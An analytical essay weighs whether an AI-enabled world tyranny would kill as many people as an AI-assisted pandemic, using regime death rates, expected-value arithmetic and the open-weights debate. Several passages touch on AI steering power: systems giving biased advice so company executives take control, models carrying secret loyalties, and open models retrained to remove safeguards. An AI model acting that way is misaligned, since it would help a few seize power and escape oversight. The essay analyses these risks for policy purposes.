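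This would require AI that reliably pursues the goals its owners give it, which developers cannot yet guarantee. A dictator would also have to hand over control while he was alive, or trust his successors to do it. Using what it calls a highly simplified calculation, 80,000 Hours estimates a chance below 1% of stable totalitarianism, in which a regime dominates much or all of the world and lasts indefinitely. AI must be much more likely to help a single country's dictatorship survive for a few more decades.

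If AI kept a regime from changing its policies, the effect on the death toll would depend on when it began to do so. Stalin's successors could begin freeing prisoners within weeks of his death because nothing bound them to his policies. An AI system that enforced the policies of 1937 would have prevented those releases. If it had enforced the policies of 1975 instead, it would have preserved a dictatorship that killed far fewer of its own people than it had under Stalin.

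## Would an entrenched AI-enabled tyranny be a mass-casualty outcome?

Suppose a dictatorship ruled all 8 billion people and used AI to remove the forces that have ended past dictatorships. If it killed one person in 2,000 each year, it would kill 100 million people in 25 years. At the rate Brazil's military rulers killed people, reaching that total would take about 70,000 years. Whether such a regime would cause mass casualties therefore depends mainly on which past governments it resembled.

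The question matters because some writers treat tyranny as the lesser evil. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, an online forum post, argues that advanced AI could make weapons that are cheap, hugely destructive and almost impossible to defend against, so governments would have to keep the most capable AI to themselves. The post concludes that this would probably be tolerable even under a dictatorship. In its scenario, most people would lose their political power but survive, and AI would create so much wealth that a few generous rulers could give everyone a good life.

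### The argument and its sources

The opposing argument starts from the death tolls of the twentieth century. It has five premises:

1. Totalitarian regimes killed tens of millions of people in less than a century.
2. They could do so because nobody under their rule was able to stop them.
3. Foreign armies or the death of a leader ended the worst of the killing, and AI could protect a regime against both.
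4. A regime with this protection would kill at a rate comparable to theirs.
5. It would rule enough people for long enough to kill as many as an AI-assisted attack would.

If all five are true, an entrenched tyranny is a mass-casualty outcome, and anyone who would accept a higher risk of tyranny to prevent an attack must count the deaths each could cause.

The economist Bryan Caplan supplied much of the argument in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He put the civilian dead at over 100 million and argued that totalitarian regimes could have lasted much longer if they had chosen their successors more carefully. He focused more on brain scans, genetic screening and longer lifespans for leaders than on AI. 80,000 Hours repeats the 100 million figure and applies the argument to AI. Its newer profile, *Extreme power concentration*,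 cites the Khmer Rouge as an example of what a small group with unchecked power can do. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a post on the EA Forum, goes furthest, arguing that a world government strong enough to prevent every man-made catastrophe would itself be a catastrophic risk, because states have so often massacred or starved their own people.

The first premise is sound, although the usual estimate is too high for the best-known regimes. Caplan used estimates of 20 million deaths for the Soviet Union, 25 million for Nazi Germany and 65 million for Mao's China. The better evidence supports a total of 52 to 73 million for those three regimes and the Khmer Rouge. The second and third premises are plausible but only partly tested. The fourth has the least support, and the size of the death toll depends on it.

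### From a death rate to a death toll

The calculation is simple:

Expected deaths = annual death rate × population × years

If a tyranny killed 0.05% of a world population of 8 billion each year, 4 million people would die annually and 100 million would die in 25 years. This rate is only an illustration, chosen between the rates for Mao and Stalin when famine deaths are excluded. The table repeats the calculation with rates from real regimes, including two military dictatorships that killed far fewer people.

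| Source of the rate | Deaths per 1,000 a year | World deaths a year | World deaths in 25 years | Time to reach 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalin, with famine | 3.0 | 24 million | 600 million | 4 years |
| Stalin, without famine | 1.0 | 8 million | 200 million | 12.5 years |
| Illustration | 0.5 | 4 million | 100 million | 25 years |
| Mao, without famine | 0.2 | 1.6 million | 40 million | 62.5 years |
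| Argentina's military rulers | 0.05 | 380,000 | 9.5 million | 260 years |
| Brazil's military rulers | 0.0002 | 1,400 | 36,000 | 70,000 years |

The last two rows use Greitens's figures of 1,280 killings a year in Argentina and 18 in Brazil, with populations of about 27 million and 100 million. Human rights groups put Argentina's toll about three times higher, which would still leave its rate far below Stalin's. At the Khmer Rouge's rate, the world would lose 100 million people in about nine weeks. The formula becomes inaccurate soon after that because it holds the population constant.

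Every row is also calculated for a single regime that rules the world. 80,000 Hours thinks totalitarianism may be more likely to shape the future through the capture of one powerful country. At 0.05% a year, a dictatorship over 1.4 billion people would kill 700,000 annually and take about 140 years to reach 100 million deaths. At the same rate, a dictatorship over 100 million people would take 2,000 years. Such a regime would be a disaster for its subjects, but it would have to kill at roughly Stalin's rate or faster for its toll to be comparable to a very large pandemic's.

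The answer also depends on the threshold for a mass-casualty outcome. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) sets the threshold for the devastation of civilisation at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a comparable economic collapse. Today, 15% is 1.2 billion people. A world regime would take 50 years to kill that many at Stalin's rate and 300 years at 0.05% a year, and it is doubtful whether deaths spread over three centuries count as one event.

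These totals don't account for how likely the regime is. 80,000 Hours multiplies a 25% chance that technology will make permanent rule possible within about a century, a 25% chance that someone will try it, and a 5% chance that the attempt will succeed, which gives about 0.3%. If the regime then killed 0.05% of the world's people each year for a thousand years, it would kill 4 billion, so the expected toll would be about 12 million. Caplan gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. His figure gives an expected toll of 200 million. Both 80,000 Hours and Caplan acknowledge that their probabilities are guesses, and the two estimates cover different periods.

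### Choosing the reference class

Stalin, Hitler, Mao and Pol Pot are a poor sample of dictators to base a forecast on, because people study them for having killed so many. Almost six billion people now live in countries without free and fair elections, according to 80,000 Hours. If their governments killed 0.05% of them each year, 3 million people would die annually. That rate could describe today's unfree countries only if the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's figure of about 245,000 conflict deaths in 2025 were too low by a factor of twelve.

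Defenders of the argument can reply that an expected toll depends more on the rare worst case than on the typical one. Suppose a world tyranny has a one-in-ten chance of killing at Stalin's rate and would otherwise kill at Argentina's. The expected toll is then 2.7 million deaths a year, which reaches 100 million in about 36 years, and almost nine-tenths of it comes from the Stalin case. If the chance of that case is one in a hundred, the expected toll falls to about 600,000 a year and takes more than 160 years to reach 100 million. People who agree about the history can therefore make very different forecasts, depending on how likely they think the worst case is.

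The best reason to expect another Stalin would be that the new ruler had similar aims. Caplan argues that totalitarian regimes needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to overcome ordinary people's resistance to becoming willing servants of the state. A ruler who wanted only wealth and security would have no reason to do this. 80,000 Hours suggests that someone who would use AI to seize power is likely to have other bad traits. This is reasonable, but Kim found a clearly higher risk of mass killing only under revolutionary leaders with exclusionary ideologies, not under leaders of ordinary coups. Forecasts should therefore depend more on what a would-be ruler believes than on the fact that he seized power.

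### Famine and years of upheaval

Most deaths under the four regimes came from famine in poor farming societies. A rich country with mechanised farms and large food reserves is much less likely to starve by mistake. If famine deaths are left out, a world regime with Mao's record would need about 60 years, rather than seven, to kill 100 million people. AI might make hunger rarer still by increasing food production.

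This objection lowers the estimate a good deal, but it does not remove the danger. Excluding famine deaths, Stalin's rate is still twice the illustrative 0.05%. Famine can also strike a mostly urban country, as it did in North Korea. City dwellers rely on others for water, medicine and electricity as well as food, so an indifferent government could let many of them die without taking anyone's harvest. Greater wealth would make such deaths cheaper to prevent, but the government would still have to want to prevent them. One reply to *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* makes this point against the paper's hopes for generous rulers, adding that many people's urge to dominate others is stronger than their altruism.

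The killing was also concentrated in upheavals such as the Great Leap Forward and the Second World War. Multiplying an average rate by centuries of rule assumes that such upheavals would keep recurring. If a world regime instead killed at Stalin's rate for ten years and at Argentina's from then on, it would kill 240 million people in the first decade and 38 million in the following century. In that case, making the regime permanent would add relatively few deaths to those caused by establishing it.

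An AI-enabled tyranny might also begin without violence. 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which the executives of two AI companies gain control of the United States without force, through biased advice from their systems. But an established ruler can still create a new upheaval, as Mao did with the Cultural Revolution. A longer rule should therefore raise the estimated death toll, but by less than multiplying annual deaths by years in power would imply.

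### A ruler with nothing to fear

Dictators often kill because they fear losing power. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have no practical reason to torture dissidents. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects similarly to its prediction that a world government would execute its opponents, arguing that a government with sufficiently powerful AI could ignore them. The post's author replies that Bostrom's proposal does not assume AI of that kind. A surveillance state run by people would still fear revolt and find it useful to blame unpopular groups for its failures.

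Even complete security would remove only one motive for killing. 80,000 Hours notes that spite and fanatical ideology would remain, and that a secure ruler would face no consequences for acting on them. Caplan observes that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, but that later Soviet leaders kept the country in fear by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. Secure regimes have thus killed at very different rates, so security alone is a poor predictor of either mass murder or restraint.

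Technology could weaken the ideological motive too. Caplan suggests that drugs or genetic engineering might make people so docile that a totalitarian government could get what it wanted without much violence. Such a regime might kill too few people to count as a mass-casualty outcome, but it would still be unacceptable. Caplan also wonders whether an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. That judgement concerns suffering and lost freedom, so it does not require a high death toll.

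### Comparison with an engineered pandemic

An AI-assisted pandemic that killed 100 million people might do so within a year or two, whereas the illustrative tyranny would take 25 years. The tyranny would kill 4 million people a year, somewhat fewer than the average of 5.5 million excess deaths a year during COVID-19 from 2020 to 2023. The regime could hide its killings more easily, because about 60 million people already die each year and it would control the death registers. But pandemics subside as people become immune or receive vaccines, while an entrenched regime could go on killing for generations.

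Neither outcome has a firm upper limit on deaths short of the whole population. Bostrom considers a hypothetical biological technology that could kill billions of people in a single malicious act. Huemer (2020), in *The Case for Tyranny*, imagines a home device for genetic engineering that could produce a virus as contagious as COVID-19 and as deadly as AIDS. He expects that, among 8 billion people, somebody would use it. He argues that until now only governments could kill more than a few thousand people, but that technology keeps making destruction easier.

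No terrorist has killed close to this many people. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* notes that the median death toll of the non-state attacks in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents is zero. That is reassuring about the typical attacker but is little guide to the worst one, since a single success could outweigh all the failures. Past tyrannies provide a great deal of evidence, though it may not apply to a future with AI, while engineered pandemics have no real precedent.

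The largest difference between them is that an engineered disease might kill everyone, whereas a ruler normally wants subjects. Even under the Khmer Rouge, at least three-quarters of Cambodians survived. Huemer calculates that if humanity would otherwise last another million years, about 100 trillion people have yet to live, so a one-in-a-million risk of extinction amounts to an average loss of 100 million lives. By that reckoning, the risk is as bad as 25 years of the illustrative tyranny. But nearly all of those lives belong to people who would never be born, so demographers would class them with lost births, not deaths. Whether to give them the same weight as deaths is an ethical question.

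A tyranny could also cause a pandemic. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes militaries among the groups that might use AI to kill everyone. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that a world surveillance state would look for the most destructive technologies to deter rebels, and would suppress research by others that might have produced defences. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Accidents are a danger too, and Caplan notes that the fear of reporting bad news makes totalitarian leaders less likely to see disasters coming.

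Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule also produces some of the people who would want to destroy civilisation. His main example is a character in a Chinese science-fiction novel who invites aliens to invade after Red Guards kill her father, so this is a hypothesis to test, not evidence. 80,000 Hours, however, accepts that terrorists would be much less likely to obtain biological weapons if only one actor had access to dangerous AI. Everyone would still be exposed to whoever held that monopoly.

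### Open weights and central oversight

The dispute over open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, involves the most direct trade-off between these dangers. Users can retrain such a model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. According to Astral Codex Ten, more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI, have signed an open letter supporting open weights. Critics fear that criminals will use the models for hacking or for help with biological weapons.

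It is tempting to argue that governments should leave open weights alone because tyranny kills more people than terrorism. But that follows only if restricting them would make tyranny more likely:

Change in expected deaths = (change in the chance of an attack × deaths in an attack) + (change in the chance of tyranny × deaths under tyranny)

Suppose an attack and a tyranny would each kill 100 million people, and a ban would lower the chance of an attack by one percentage point. The ban would save an expected 1 million lives. If it also raised the chance of tyranny by two points, it would cause an expected 2 million deaths and do more harm than good. If it had no effect on the chance of tyranny, the death toll under tyranny wouldn't matter to the decision, however large it was. And if the ban made tyranny less likely, a higher death toll under tyranny would strengthen the case for it.

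Supporters of openness say a ban would make tyranny more likely. Astral Codex Ten compares people who own their AI to free yeomen, and people who can use it only on a company's terms to serfs. The reply to *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that ordinary people gained political rights when firearms made them dangerous to their rulers, and that they would lose those rights if only the powerful had dangerous AI. Its example is North Korea, where the government has nuclear weapons and citizens have no comparable threat against it. Caplan likewise prefers to leave new technologies in private hands and watch closely how governments use them.

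The benefit may be smaller than this suggests. A dictator can download an open model as easily as a dissident can, and has far more computers to run it on. Sania and colleagues found that the features of AI systems that help authoritarian rule, such as pooled personal data and weak oversight, do not require very advanced AI and appear under every type of government. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the best open models are about six months behind the closed ones, and adds that people with a model's weights can use it but cannot improve on it as a leading company could. If progress became very fast, a six-month lead could be decisive.

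Openness could also lead to tyranny by way of a disaster. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that the further dangerous AI spreads, the more intrusive governments will have to be to control it later. Bostrom expects that if terrorists destroyed a few cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Astral Codex Ten predicts a milder version, in which even a small AI-assisted attack would lead a panicked government to ban open weights. It still recommends waiting, because AI should make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, which would give governments a warning. But it acknowledges that attacks are so rare, and AI is advancing so quickly, that the first AI-assisted attack might already be very deadly.

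Central oversight ranges from testing a few dangerous models to watching everyone all the time, and the risk of tyranny varies with it. Bostrom describes an extreme version in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones that AI monitors. He says this system could protect a despot from rebellion, and that a world government would be a single point of failure. He does not say whether the benefits would outweigh these dangers. Caplan puts the chance of lasting world totalitarianism at 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall over the next thousand years, and at 25% if it falls to one. These numbers are guesses, but they are a strong reason to avoid a single world authority. They are much less relevant to whether one country should require safety tests before a company releases a model's weights.

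Some measures would reduce both dangers. 80,000 Hours recommends sharing the most capable AI widely when that is safe, and otherwise giving access to several trusted bodies, such as legislatures and auditors. It also favours checking models for secret loyalties to their builders, which would make it harder for a company or an official to use AI to seize power. None of these measures requires publishing the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.
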